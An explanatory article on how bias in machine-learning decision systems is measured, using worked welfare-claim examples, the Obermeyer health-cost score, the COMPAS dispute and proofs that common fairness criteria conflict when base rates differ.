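# Why bias in machine-learning systems can be reduced but not removed, and how intersectional bias goes undetected until someone complains

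## What bias in a machine-learning system is and how it is measured

Bias in a machine-learning system is a systematic difference in how the system treats groups of people or in the errors it makes about them. Employers use such systems to screen job applicants, welfare agencies to pick out claims for investigation, and hospitals to rank patients for extra care. Any of these systems can disadvantage a group without anyone having planned it, either by selecting its members less often or by being wrong about them more often. Whether such a difference counts as bias depends on the reference standard an observer uses to judge the results, such as the truth about each case or an equal share for each group.

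### From past cases to a decision

A machine-learning model is a formula that a computer fits to past cases. For example, a welfare agency that wants to find wrongly paid claims might gather old claims that its investigators have already examined. Each claim has features, which are recorded facts such as income, household size and postcode, and a label, which records whether the investigators judged it wrongly paid. The computer adjusts the formula until its predictions match the labels as closely as possible, on average over all the cases. Developers set some cases aside and test the finished model on those, because its accuracy on the cases used for fitting is a poor guide to its accuracy on new ones. The model learns to predict the labels, so if the investigators were often wrong, it learns to repeat their mistakes.

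For each new claim, the model produces a score, usually a number between 0 and 1 that serves as a probability. A score of 0.35 means that roughly 35 in 100 claims of this kind should turn out to be wrong. Someone then has to choose a threshold, and the agency flags every claim that scores above it. A common choice is 0.5, according to *Score Functions, Calibration, and Fairness*, a textbook chapter, but the mathematics doesn't require it. The threshold should depend on how bad each kind of mistake is. Let F be the harm from flagging a sound claim, M the harm from missing a bad one, and p the probability that the claim is bad. The average harm is p × M if the agency leaves the claim alone and (1 − p) × F if it flags it. Flagging is therefore less harmful whenever p exceeds F / (F + M). If a miss does four times as much harm as a false alarm, the threshold should be 0.2.

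Course notes from the University of Toronto credit Corbett-Davies and colleagues with a theorem that applying a single threshold on the true probability to everybody gives the lowest total expected cost. The result requires a score that means the same thing for every group, a property called calibration. It also adds up costs regardless of who bears them, and the notes treat that framework as the contested part.

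### Four figures from 1,000 people

Suppose the agency runs its model on 1,000 people, of whom 200 warrant a flag. That share, 20%, is the base rate. The model flags 200 people and is right about 140 of them. It therefore wrongly flags 60 people, misses 60 who warrant a flag, and correctly leaves 740 unflagged.

| | Warrant a flag | Do not warrant a flag | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 140 | 60 | 200 |
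| Not flagged | 60 | 740 | 800 |
| Total | 200 | 800 | 1,000 |

Four figures describe the model's behaviour.

- The selection rate is the share of everyone that the model flags: 200 / 1,000 = 20%.
- The false positive rate is the share wrongly flagged among people who do not warrant a flag: 60 / 800 = 7.5%.
- The predictive value is the share rightly flagged among all those flagged: 140 / 200 = 70%.
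- The share missed is the part of those who warrant a flag that the model passes over: 60 / 200 = 30%.

The 60 false alarms can seem few or many, depending on the denominator. An agency can truthfully report that it wrongly flags only 7.5% of people with sound claims. A claimant who receives a letter from investigators may care more that 30% of such letters go to people who did nothing wrong. Overall accuracy, which developers often quote first, is less informative than either figure. It is 88% here (880 correct answers out of 1,000), but a model that flagged nobody would reach 80%.

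Moving the threshold reduces one type of error but increases the other. If the agency raised it so that the model flagged only 120 people, 100 of them correctly, the false positive rate would fall to 2.5% and the predictive value would rise to 83%, but the model would miss half of the bad claims.

An analyst looks for bias by computing the same figures separately for each group. Suppose the 1,000 people consist of two groups of 500, each with 100 people who warrant a flag, and the errors are distributed as follows.

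| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 80 | 120 |
| Rightly flagged | 64 | 76 |
| Selection rate | 16% | 24% |
| False positive rate | 4% | 11% |
| Predictive value | 80% | 63% |
| Share missed | 36% | 24% |

The totals match those in the first table, so the overall false positive rate is still 7.5%. But a person in group B with a sound claim is now nearly three times as likely to be investigated as a similar person in group A. Which group is worse off depends on what happens after a flag. If a flag led to a visit from a nurse instead of an investigator, group A would be worse off, because the model misses a larger share of its sick members.

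The difference also has to be systematic. False positive rates of 4% and 11% differ by far more than chance would produce if each rate is based on 400 people. If each were based on only 25, the difference would be one false alarm against about three, which could easily be chance. The two groups here have equal base rates, but when base rates differ, no realistic model can make all of these figures equal at once.

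The share missed is also called the false negative rate, and the predictive value is also called precision. Mitchell, Potash and colleagues (2018), in *Prediction-Based Decisions and Fairness*, blamed the field's rapid growth for its "wildly inconsistent terminology and notation", so a reader comparing two audits should check the denominators before the labels.

### Other things people mean by "bias"

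In statistics, an estimate is biased if it is consistently off in the same direction, unlike random error, which averages out. A bathroom scale that reads two kilos heavy for everyone is biased in this sense, even though it treats all its users alike. A system can also match the facts and still give some people reason to object. In 2018, women made up 5% of the chief executives of Fortune 500 companies, so an image search for "CEO" that returned 5% women would have been accurate but open to objection. The US standards agency NIST set out the statistical meaning in *Towards a Standard for Identifying and Managing Bias in Artificial Intelligence* (2022) and judged it too narrow to cover the risks of AI systems.

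US law adds two meanings of bias under Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which forbids employers to discriminate because of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. Disparate treatment is intentional discrimination, such as rejecting an applicant for being a woman. A gap in a model's error rates does not establish disparate treatment, since the gap can arise without anyone intending it. Disparate impact covers practices that look neutral but disadvantage one group more than others. The Supreme Court recognised it in 1971 in *Griggs v. Duke Power*, where the company required a high-school education or a pass in a general intelligence test. The lower courts had found no intentional discrimination, but both requirements disproportionately disadvantaged Black applicants and employees and had little to do with success in the job.

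Even under this doctrine, a measured gap does not by itself make a hiring model unlawful. The claimant must first show that a particular practice causes the disparity. The employer can then defend the practice as job-related and consistent with business necessity. If that succeeds, the claimant can still win by showing that the employer refuses to adopt an equally effective alternative with less disparity.

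How much of the doctrine will survive is in dispute. In June 2026, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel argued in *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026) that liability for effects alone is unconstitutional because it pushes employers to make decisions by race to even out their numbers. It said disparate impact should serve only to expose likely intentional discrimination. The National Law Review's *DOJ Reinterprets Title VII Disparate Impact* (2026) notes that the opinion binds federal agencies but is not a court ruling, and its earlier article, *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution* (2026), says the opinion does not end private lawsuits or claims under state law. The law professors Pauline Kim and Olatunde Johnson reply that the opinion relies on a wrong account of how the standard of proof works, in an essay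 whose abstract appears in Legal Theory Blog's *Kim & Johnson on the Constitutionality of Disparate Impact* (2026). SHRM's *EEOC Rescinds Longstanding Employee Selection Guidelines* (2026) reported in December that the EEOC, the federal employment agency, had approved a final rule rescinding its decades-old guidelines on employee selection, which cover how employers assess such gaps. These developments affect the legal consequences of the gaps in US courts and agencies, but not the calculations in the tables.

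### Where the differences come from

Suresh and Guttag (2019), in *A Framework for Understanding Unintended Consequences of Machine Learning*, argue that "biased data" is too vague a diagnosis to act on. They give the invented example of two colleagues whose models do worse by women. One is building a smile detector. Her training data includes too few women, so the problem shrinks when she collects more photographs of them. The other is predicting which job candidates are suitable, from ratings that human assessors gave to earlier candidates. Collecting more records of women changes nothing, because he already had plenty and the ratings do not measure what he thinks they do.

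Skewed training data is a common source of bias. Researchers have trained many image classifiers on ImageNet, a collection of 1.2 million labelled pictures. About 45% of these pictures came from the United States, 2.1% from India and 1% from China. Suresh and Guttag cite a test in which a classifier trained on ImageNet was worse at recognising a "bridegroom" in pictures from Pakistan or India than in pictures from North America and Western Europe.

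Poor labels bias a model even when the records cover everyone. A model meant to predict crime usually learns from arrests, and arrests depend on where the police look as well as on who offends. Collecting more arrest records only teaches the model the pattern of policing more exactly. Poor labels also make bias harder to measure. The false positive rate and the share missed are both calculated as if the labels were correct, so if the labels are wrong for one group, that group's error rates are wrong too.

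A lack of data harms small groups even when the sample mirrors the population. Fitting minimises the average error over all cases, so a group that makes up 5% of the cases contributes only about 5% of the average. A formula that suits the other 95% can score well overall while fitting the minority badly. Predictions for that group are also less certain because they are based on few examples.

Populations also change after training. Data that described Boston well 30 years ago will probably not describe its residents today, and current data from Boston may not describe Indianapolis well. A model can pass every test at release and become less accurate later, even if its code stays the same.

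Finally, some recorded features are proxies, meaning that they stand in for something else. A doctor's prescription for pain medication may stand in for the patient's pain, and a postcode for ethnicity. Proxies like postcode are why the most obvious remedy, removing ethnicity from the data, fails.

### Why deleting race or sex is not enough

Removing the sensitive attribute from the data, an approach researchers call fairness through unawareness, prevents the model from using that attribute directly, but the model can still use data that correlate with it. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025) gives the example of a bank that trains a model on twenty years of loans, with no column for skin colour. If postcode correlates with racial origin, and people in some postcodes defaulted more often, the model will give lower scores to applicants from those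 postcodes, and the effect will fall along racial lines.

The bank could also delete the postcode, but other features tend to carry the same information. *Now You See Me Now You Don't* (2026) lists surnames and occupations as proxies alongside postcodes. It distinguishes a simple proxy, which is a single feature linked to the protected attribute, from a complex proxy, which is a set of features linked to it only in combination. According to *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025), browsing history is a complex proxy because the whole list of page visits may reveal a person's gender even though no single visit does. A developer who inspects features one by one will miss complex proxies.

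It is also not obvious which features to remove. The US Federal Reserve counts a feature as a proxy only if it predicts the outcome solely through its association with a group. A postcode would often not meet that definition, because it may also reflect a factory closure that makes repayment harder for everyone nearby. Removing it discards that relevant information along with the information about group membership. The legal scholars Solon Barocas and Andrew Selbst argued that the only way to guarantee that decisions never systematically disadvantage a protected group is to accept lower overall accuracy. The size of that loss has to be measured for each system.

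Deleting an attribute such as sex from the data can even create a bias that was not there before. COMPAS is a risk score that US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend, and the Toronto notes report that in its data, women reoffend less often than men with the same score. Suppose 80 men and 20 women have records that are identical apart from sex, and 40 of the men (50%) and 6 of the women (30%) go on to reoffend. A model without data on sex has to give all 100 people the same score, and the most accurate one is 46%. That overstates each woman's risk by 16 percentage points and understates each man's by four. Including sex would make the score more accurate for both groups, though whether a court should use it is a separate question. An agency or bank that deletes the attribute altogether also cannot compute the figures by group, because it has no record of who belongs to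 which group.

Two claims about this kind of bias need testing. The first is that developers can reduce it but never remove it. If a correction left no measurable gap, by a standard stated in advance, that would count against the claim, at least for that gap and that standard. The second is that intersectional bias goes undetected until someone complains. Intersectional bias affects people who share two or more attributes, such as Black women over 50, and comparisons by race alone or sex alone understate or miss it. One case that researchers or journalists uncovered without a complaint is enough to refute the second claim as a universal rule, but how often complaints bring the harm to light is a harder question.

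## Choosing what a system should be compared with

In the earlier example of 1,000 welfare claims, the model flagged 16% of group A and 24% of group B. Someone who thinks the agency should investigate both groups equally often will call that biased. But judging whether the model improves on the investigators it replaces requires knowing how often they flagged each group. If they flagged 10% of group A and 30% of group B, the model has narrowed the gap from 20 percentage points to 8, though the figures alone don't determine which comparison is right.

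Five standards are common: recorded outcomes, equal selection rates, the human process that the system replaces, the same person as a member of a different group, and true need or merit. The same system can be fair by one standard and biased by another, as is the case with a score that US hospitals used to select patients for extra care.

### A health score that predicted cost

In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019), Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues examined a commercial score for choosing patients for care-management programmes, which offer extra nurses and appointments to people with complex illnesses. By industry estimates, health systems applied tools of this kind to about 200 million people in the United States each year. The researchers used one large academic hospital's records from 2013 to 2015, covering 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients. They had the score's inputs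 and outputs, which outsiders rarely see for a commercial product, and data on the patients' later health. The hospital automatically referred patients in the top 3% of scores to its programme and asked doctors to consider anyone in the top 45%.

The developer had built the score from insurance claims, excluding race, to predict the next year's medical costs. It predicted costs about equally well for Black and White patients. At the median score, costs the next year averaged $5,147 for Black patients and $4,995 for White patients. In the top 5% of scores, they averaged $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for White patients.

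The forecast of cost was accurate, but it understated how ill Black patients were. At the threshold for automatic selection, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions, 26.3% more than the White patients' average of 3.8. At equal scores, they also had more severe high blood pressure, diabetes, kidney failure and anaemia. The forecast understated their illness because Black patients cost $1,801 less per year than White patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. All the patients had insurance, so the researchers considered other possible explanations for the lower cost, such as transport, competing demands from work and children, distrust of the health system and doctors' perceptions of Black patients.

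To see how this affected selection, the team ran a simulation in which they repeatedly replaced a healthier White patient just above the threshold with a sicker Black patient from just below it, until the patients on either side were equally ill. This raised the Black share of automatically selected patients from 17.7% to 46.5%. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) attributes that rise to a change of label, but the figures come from the simulation, which used the illnesses patients turned out to have. A real model has to predict those illnesses, and the change was smaller when the team trained three new models on the hospital's data and tested them on held-out patients.

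| Label the model predicts | Black share of the top 3% | Share of all costs in the top 3% | Share of all active chronic conditions in the top 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable cost (emergencies and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

Predicting illness instead of cost nearly doubled the share of Black patients among those the model ranked as highest-risk. It also made the model worse at finding expensive patients and better at finding sick ones, so whether accuracy fell depends on which patients the programme is meant to find.

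The manufacturer then repeated the analysis on 3.7 million of its own patients. At equal scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions in total than White patients. The team kept the same features and fitting method but used a new label that combined health with cost, which cut the excess by 84%, to 7,758. Doctors had corrected little of the disparity. The patients enrolled were 19.2% Black, compared with 18.3% if the hospital had picked at random among people with similar scores.

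These results concern one product and data from more than a decade ago. FOX 5 NY's *NY investigating UnitedHealth over use of allegedly racially biased algorithm* reported that New York's financial and health regulators responded by telling UnitedHealth either to show that the product, Impact Pro, did not discriminate or to stop using it. A 2025 follow-up, *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases*, re-examined the choice of label using a metric based on how easily a model learns from each group's records. High-risk Black and White patients differed by 0.47 on this metric when the label was total cost. Using chronic conditions as the label made that difference indistinguishable from zero, but a difference persisted among lower-risk patients. So a correction can leave no measurable gap by one measure in one part of the population while a gap remains elsewhere.

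The original score performs as follows under the five standards. The selection rates are calculated from the Black share of the sample (11.9%) and of the top 3% (17.7%).

| Compared with | Result |
|---|---|
| Recorded cost | Costs are nearly equal at each score, so there is little sign of bias |
| Equal selection rates | The hospital selects about 4.5% of Black and 2.8% of White patients, so Black patients appear to be favoured |
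| Doctors working without the score | Unknown, because the study had no such group |
| The same patient with another race | No change, because race is not an input |
| Illness | Black patients are sicker at the same score, so the score is biased against them |

### Recorded outcomes

Most developers start by comparing a system with recorded outcomes, because they already have the records. This comparison assumes that the records measure what matters and exist for everyone. Loan repayment records meet the first condition fairly well, since a lender knows whether the money came back.

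*Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms* (Coston, 2026) describes a model for detecting welfare fraud at the UK's Department for Work and Pensions. Fraud requires intent, which is hard to establish, so the department used any inaccuracy in a claim as the label, which mixed cheating with honest mistakes. Investigations later found larger errors for some groups, including groups defined by age and disability. As with arrest records, testing the model against its own label can't expose the flaw. *Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* makes the same point about the health score, where cost would have passed a conventional validity check as a reliable, well-measured quantity.

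Coston proposes a check that developers can run before release. They compare how well the model predicts an acceptable outcome, such as a student's grades, with how well it predicts something it should not predict, such as race. If it does not predict the acceptable outcome clearly better, they have reason to reconsider the whole task. In an admissions example, the model passed the check for gender but not for race. A failure is inconclusive, however, because a sound model can also fail the check.

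### Outcomes that nobody could observe

The second condition, that a record exists for everyone, fails when an earlier decision determined whose outcomes were recorded. A lender learns about repayment only from people who got a loan, and a welfare agency learns about fraud only from people it investigated. Researchers call this the selective labels problem, after *The Selective Labels Problem*, a 2017 paper that illustrated it with bail. Judges learn whether defendants would return to court only by releasing them. The example of 1,000 claims counted 60 bad claims that the model missed, but an agency that investigates only flagged claims would have no record of those 60.

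D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, describes encountering the problem while advising a small-loans company. The company could check the model's decisions where it was stricter than the loan officers, because the officers had made those loans and the borrowers had repaid or defaulted. It had no data to check the cases where the model was more lenient, because no loan had been made.

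Suppose a model would approve 200 applicants from one group, and the officers had approved only 100 of them, of whom 90 repaid. The repayment rate among the model's choices would be 45% if the other 100 would all have defaulted, and 95% if they would all have repaid. If the officers had approved 190 of the model's 200 choices in a second group, the range there would be only five percentage points. The uncertainty is greatest for the group the officers turned away most often, which is usually the group an auditor is most worried about.

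One way to fill in the missing outcomes is to predict them with another model, as *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) does. This works only to the extent that refused applicants resemble accepted ones. Checking some cases at random is more reliable. The US tax authority, the IRS, chooses a small share of its audits at random, and *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits* (Elzayn, Smith and colleagues, 2024) used nearly 72,000 of them to estimate what different selection rules would have found. A lender or court can rarely do the same, because it would have to make loans or release defendants at random.

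### Equal selection rates

An auditor can compare selection rates without the missing outcomes, because the comparison requires knowing only who was selected. But the auditor must assume that the groups should be selected equally often, either because their members are equally eligible or because any difference in eligibility should not count.

In US tax audits, a gap in rates between groups pointed to a real problem, which a second standard confirmed. The IRS doesn't record race, so Elzayn and colleagues estimated it from names and neighbourhoods for about 148 million returns. They found that the agency audited Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of others. On its own, that gap could have meant that Black taxpayers underreported more. But among people claiming the Earned Income Tax Credit, a benefit for low-paid workers, the IRS audited Black claimants more often than others who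 had underreported similar amounts.

The same comparison gives the wrong answer for the health score. Black patients were already over-represented among those selected, so an auditor would have found no bias against them. Adjusting the score to equalise selection rates would have cut the Black share from 17.7% to 11.9%, taking places from the sicker group.

### The human process being replaced

A hospital or agency deciding whether to adopt a system has to compare it with the alternative, which is usually a person making the decision. This comparison assumes that the person's decisions are an acceptable baseline. It is most reliable when cases are randomly assigned to get the system's help. *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) reports such a trial with 4,681 cases in child protection, where workers decide which reports of maltreatment to investigate. Giving workers access to an algorithm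 reduced hospital admissions for child injuries by 21% and reduced official surveillance of Black children. *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector* (Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo) reports a similar trial with 4,752 referrals in Northampton County, which found no evidence that a risk score widened racial disparities.

Both trials tested people using a score, and the score alone may behave differently. A study described by the Pulitzer Center found that another child-protection tool, in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, would on its own have recommended investigating two-thirds of the Black children reported and about half of the others. GroupLens' *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (2022) credits the workers with narrowing that gap, though most weren't trying to. The tool counted a parent's old criminal record as a risk, while the workers considered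 what it revealed about the present. Evaluating only the combined system gives little idea of what would happen if the county removed the workers.

*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) compared bail decisions in Dane County, Wisconsin, by judges alone, judges with a risk score, and the score alone. Judges received the score in a random selection of hearings. Nobody can observe what people given cash bail would have done without it, but randomisation partly solves this problem because the two groups of arrestees should contain about the same number who would offend if released. Suppose judges with the score impose bail equally often, but ten fewer of the people they release go on to offend. Ten more people who would have offended must then be among those given bail, so ten fewer bail orders fell on people who would not have offended. In the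 study, the score didn't improve the judges' accuracy. Its recommendations alone would have done worse than the judges, mainly by imposing bail on too many people who didn't need it.

Matching human decisions doesn't show that a system is fair if those decisions were unfair. St George's Medical School in London used an algorithm trained on its own past admissions decisions, and Coston recounts that it learned to screen out women and racial minorities. Judged against those past decisions, the algorithm was working correctly.

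### The same person in another group

A paired test submits one case twice, changing only the signs of group membership, and checks whether the answer changes. Researchers often do this by changing the name on a résumé. Because everything else stays fixed, the tester does not need to know the right answer, and missing outcomes do not matter. The test assumes that group membership can change while everything else about the person stays the same.

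That is a fair assumption when a system uses the attribute directly. A calculator introduced in 2007 estimated a woman's chance of a successful vaginal birth after an earlier caesarean. It gave Black and Hispanic women a 15–18% lower chance than White women, with no clear biological basis, as *Clinical Algorithms and the Legacy of Race-Based Correction* recounts. Anyone could have exposed this difference by entering the same patient twice and changing only her race. A 2021 version dropped race, used clinical factors such as chronic high blood pressure instead, and predicted equally well.

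A model that never sees race automatically passes this test if the tester changes only the race field, but it may still be wrong about one group. *Race adjustments in clinical algorithms can help correct for racial disparities* studied a risk score that relies on family history, which medical records capture less completely for Black participants. The race-blind version underestimated their risk, and 66.1% of the people it placed in the top half were Black, compared with 74.4% when the score took race into account. The score that used race was better calibrated, even though it fails the paired test. A tester could also change the postcode, income and medical history, but then it's no longer clear that the two files describe the same person.

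Most paired tests of chatbots look at a single answer, so they can miss a model that treats two patients alike in one reply but may treat them differently several messages later. *Same Facts, Different Updates* (2026) measures how a model's estimates change during a conversation about medical care, after it has already made a recommendation, and compares that with a fresh one-off estimate.

### True need or merit

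The other standards are often substitutes for this one, because people usually want to know whether the sickest patients got the care or the best applicants got the jobs. This standard assumes that need or merit is definite and that someone can measure it without relying on the process suspected of bias.

The health score comes close to meeting those conditions, because a blood test measures diabetes regardless of what anyone spent on treating it. But the count of chronic conditions depends on diagnoses, and people with poor access to doctors tend to have fewer of those. If Black patients had more undiagnosed illness, the true gap was larger than 26.3%. *The path toward equal performance in medical machine learning* warns that one can't tell from observational data alone whether a difference between groups is real or comes from biased labels. Finding out may require a specially designed study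 or a second measure of health. The programme also assumed that the sickest patients would benefit most from extra care, which might be false for some of them.

In tax auditing, "true" wrongdoing has more than one definition. Elzayn and colleagues simulated audits of people claiming the tax credit. Black claimants were audited more often than others when the aim was to find overclaimed credits, which is what the IRS says its main programme looks for, but less often when the aim was to find the most unpaid tax of any kind. The largest sums came from people who hid business income, who were disproportionately not Black, while returns from Black claimants more often appeared to break the rules on claiming children. Both aims concern real breaches of tax law, so better measurement cannot settle which one to use. Pursuing total unpaid tax would also have meant more expensive audits, though it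 would have recovered more money.

### Who should choose

Developers usually choose what a system is compared with, because they have to pick a label before they can build anything. They know the data best, and only they can readily change the model. The health score's manufacturer, which cooperated once it saw the results, had a reasonable case for predicting cost, since the programme existed partly to save money. But cost was also the industry's usual choice. When the Society of Actuaries compared ten widely used products, it judged their accuracy by cost, so a developer who had switched to predicting illness would have looked worse than its competitors.

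Regulators can change that incentive by holding every firm to the same standard. It is unclear whether they had one here. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* maintains that the score broke no regulator's rule, while the New York officials in the FOX 5 NY report called discriminatory results unlawful "whether intentional or not". Public bodies also have their own interests. The IRS chose the aim that led to more audits of Black claimants, and those audits were cheaper. Professional societies sometimes intervene too. *Promoting Equity In Clinical Decision Making* reports that medical societies have begun removing race from clinical algorithms. This choice favours the paired test and, as the family-history score showed, can make predictions worse for the patients it is meant to protect.

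One reason to involve affected people is that they know things developers may not. *AI Can Be a Powerful Social Innovation for Public Health* argues that developers need to understand communities and health inequalities to avoid building existing bias into their models. A patient who had skipped appointments because there was no bus could have explained why low spending didn't mean good health. Another reason is that patients bear the harm of a missed illness, while the hospital pays for an unnecessary place in the programme. But affected people don't all want the same thing. Every extra place for a sicker Black patient came from a healthier White patient, who was also affected, and consultation can't remove that conflict.

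The choice of comparison determines whose losses count, so developers shouldn't make it alone. The body that runs the programme is better placed to make it, provided it states its purpose publicly, hears the people on both sides of the threshold, and fixes the standard before anyone sees the results. Otherwise it can pick whichever comparison makes the system look fair, and the hospital had at least three that would have done so.

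## Why the common fairness criteria cannot all be met

Researchers express a standard of fairness as a fairness criterion, a formula that requires some quantity to be equal across groups. The three most common criteria are equal selection rates, equal error rates (both false positive and false negative rates), and equal predictive value. When base rates differ between groups, it is arithmetically impossible for a useful but imperfect system to meet all three.

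### The equation that links the error figures

Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that a single equation ties the error figures to the base rate. Take a group of N people with base rate p, so that pN of them warrant a flag. If the model misses a share FNR of these people, it rightly flags pN × (1 − FNR). If its predictive value is PPV, it makes (1 − PPV) / PPV false alarms for every correct flag. Multiplying the correct flags by that ratio gives the number of people wrongly flagged, and dividing by the (1 − p)N people who do not warrant a flag gives the false positive rate:

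False positive rate = [p / (1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV) / PPV] × (1 − FNR)

Suppose a model has a positive predictive value of 70% and misses 30% of the positive cases in each of two groups of 1,000, but the groups' base rates are 50% and 20%.

| | Base rate 50% | Base rate 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Warrant a flag | 500 | 200 |
| Rightly flagged | 350 | 140 |
| Wrongly flagged | 150 | 60 |
| Do not warrant a flag | 500 | 800 |
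| False positive rate | 30% | 7.5% |

The right-hand column shows the welfare agency's 1,000 claims from earlier. A person with a sound claim in the other group is four times as likely to be investigated, although the other two measures are the same for both groups. The factor of four comes entirely from p / (1 − p), which is 1 in that group and 0.25 in the right-hand one. This difference would appear even if every label were correct.

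Chouldechova lists three options, each of which gives up one of the equalities. The agency could leave the false positive rates unequal, as in the table. It could lower the false positive rate in the group with the higher base rate from 30% to 7.5% while keeping the predictive value at 70%, but then it could flag only 125 people in that group and would miss 82.5% of the bad claims there. Or it could let the predictive values differ, crudely, by flagging 180 more people with sound claims in the group with the lower base rate. This would make both false positive rates 30% without making anybody better off, and 63% of the flags in that group would be wrong.

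### The same conflict for risk scores

The equation applies to yes-or-no flags, but many systems produce a score and leave the decision to someone else. *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) considers three conditions that a fair score might have to meet.

- Calibration within groups: in each group, 30% of the people who score 0.3 have the predicted property, and likewise for every other score.
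- Balance for the negative class: people without the property have the same average score in each group.
- Balance for the positive class: people with the property have the same average score in each group.

They proved that a score can meet all three only if the groups have equal base rates or the data allow perfect prediction.

The two groups of 1,000 show why. Let x be the average score of people without the property and y the average score of people with it. The balance conditions make x and y the same in both groups. Calibration makes the scores in each group add up to the number of people who have the property. For example, if 100 people score 0.3, their scores add up to 30, and 30 of them have the property. So 500x + 500y = 500 in one group and 800x + 200y = 200 in the other. The first equation gives y = 1 − x and the second gives y = 1 − 4x, and these agree only when x is 0 and y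 is 1. Everyone without the property must therefore score 0 and everyone with it must score 1, which is perfect prediction. If the base rates were equal, the two equations would be identical and many other values would work.

Even when equal base rates make the conditions compatible, a model may not meet them. Groups A and B in the welfare example had false positive rates of 4% and 11%, and the theorem doesn't explain that gap because both groups had a base rate of 20%.

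The theorem applies to scores from any source, including a panel of judges. *Rethinking Fairness Metrics for Multi-Class and Multi-Group Assessment* (2026) extends the conflict between equal error rates and equal predictive meaning to outcomes with more than two categories, provided the system sometimes gives the same answer to people from every category. The conflict can disappear when the outcome is a quantity, such as a cost or an income. *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness* (Elzayn and Goldin, 2026) constructs an example of an imperfect predictor that is both calibrated and balanced even though the groups' average outcomes differ.

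### The COMPAS dispute

Both results grew out of an argument about COMPAS, a score US courts use to predict reoffending. ProPublica obtained two years of scores from the sheriff's office in Broward County, Florida, through a public records request and matched them to criminal records. Its *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* counted a new arrest within two years as reoffending, and a score of 5 or more out of 10 as a prediction of higher risk.

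| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Number | 3,696 | 2,454 |
| Base rate | 51% | 39% |
| False positive rate | 44.9% | 23.5% |
| Share missed | 28.0% | 47.7% |
| Predictive value | 63% | 59% |

ProPublica concluded that the score was biased against Black defendants, because those who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as their White counterparts to get a higher-risk score. The developer, Northpointe, replied that a higher-risk score was about equally reliable for both groups. Other researchers added that the score was calibrated by race. ProPublica answered that the test might serve judges well but looks very different to the defendants it wrongly classifies.

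These figures were all compatible. With base rates of 51% and 39%, any imperfect score with equal predictive values must have at least one error rate that differs between the groups. Critics said ProPublica had set the threshold too low, but Chouldechova found that a large imbalance persisted when only scores above 7 counted as high risk. The pattern is general. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* gives the example of a calibrated score for groups with base rates of 50% and 30%. At every shared threshold, the group with the higher base rate has more false positives and fewer false negatives.

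The difference in base rates accounts for only part of the gap. With equal predictive values and equal miss rates in both groups, the equation gives a false positive rate 1.6 times as high for Black defendants as for White ones. The actual rate was 1.9 times as high, mainly because COMPAS identified 72% of Black reoffenders at the threshold used and only 52% of White ones. A court could have narrowed the gap by identifying fewer Black reoffenders, but Chouldechova calculated that matching the White false positive rate at a predictive value of 59% would have meant missing about 70% of them.

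Northpointe's tool also fell short of the company's own standard when women were compared with men. Among people rated high risk, 47.5% of the women and 61.2% of the men reoffended. The company sold a separate version for women, but Broward County didn't use it.

Both sides also relied on arrest records. Chouldechova notes that, in the national statistics of the time, police cleared only 46% of violent crimes and 19.4% of property crimes, so some people counted as false positives probably did reoffend. If police caught offenders from one group more readily, the difference in base rates would be partly an artefact, and so would the resulting conflict between the fairness criteria. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) also found that a data-processing mistake had raised the overall reoffending rate from 36.2% to 45.1%. The mistake distorted the predictive values, which Northpointe's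 defence relied on, but hardly affected the error rates.

The right fairness criterion for a court's risk score depends on how the court uses the score. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* suggests equal false positive rates for detention, because a false positive there means detaining someone who would not have offended. It suggests equal false negative rates for a screening test that only triggers a second look, and calibration for a score that a doctor reads against a single threshold. This is a sensible starting point, but judges used COMPAS for several kinds of decision at once.

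### What a coin toss can equalise

A system can meet two of the three fairness criteria at once, even if it predicts nothing, so people are wrong when they summarise these results as "no system can satisfy two fairness criteria at once". Suppose the welfare agency stops reading claims and flags each one on a coin toss. In both groups it flags half of all claims, wrongly flags half of the sound ones, and misses half of the bad ones. The selection rates and error rates are therefore equal across the groups, whatever the base rates are. Only the predictive values differ, at 50% in one group and 20% in the other.

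*The Pokémon Theorem* (Matsui Smola and Smola, 2026) proves that when base rates differ, a model can have equal selection rates and equal error rates across groups only if it flags bad and sound claims equally often. A group's selection rate is an average of the share of bad claims caught and the false positive rate, weighted by the group's base rate. A model that catches 70% of bad claims and wrongly flags 7.5% of sound ones therefore selects about 39% of the group with the higher base rate and 20% of the other. These selection rates can match only if the share caught equals the false positive rate. The paper also shows that any other pair of criteria conflicts for a useful but imperfect score, provided that each criterion applies in full, at every score or threshold. It traces such conflicts back to work on educational and employment tests in the 1960s and 1970s.

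That proviso matters in practice. An agency could flag 200 of the 1,000 people in each group and be right about 140 of them, giving both groups a selection rate of 20% and a predictive value of 70%. An auditor who looked only at the flagged cases would find two criteria met. But 45% of the 800 unflagged people in one group would have bad claims, compared with 7.5% in the other, so being cleared would be a much less reliable sign of a good claim in the first group.

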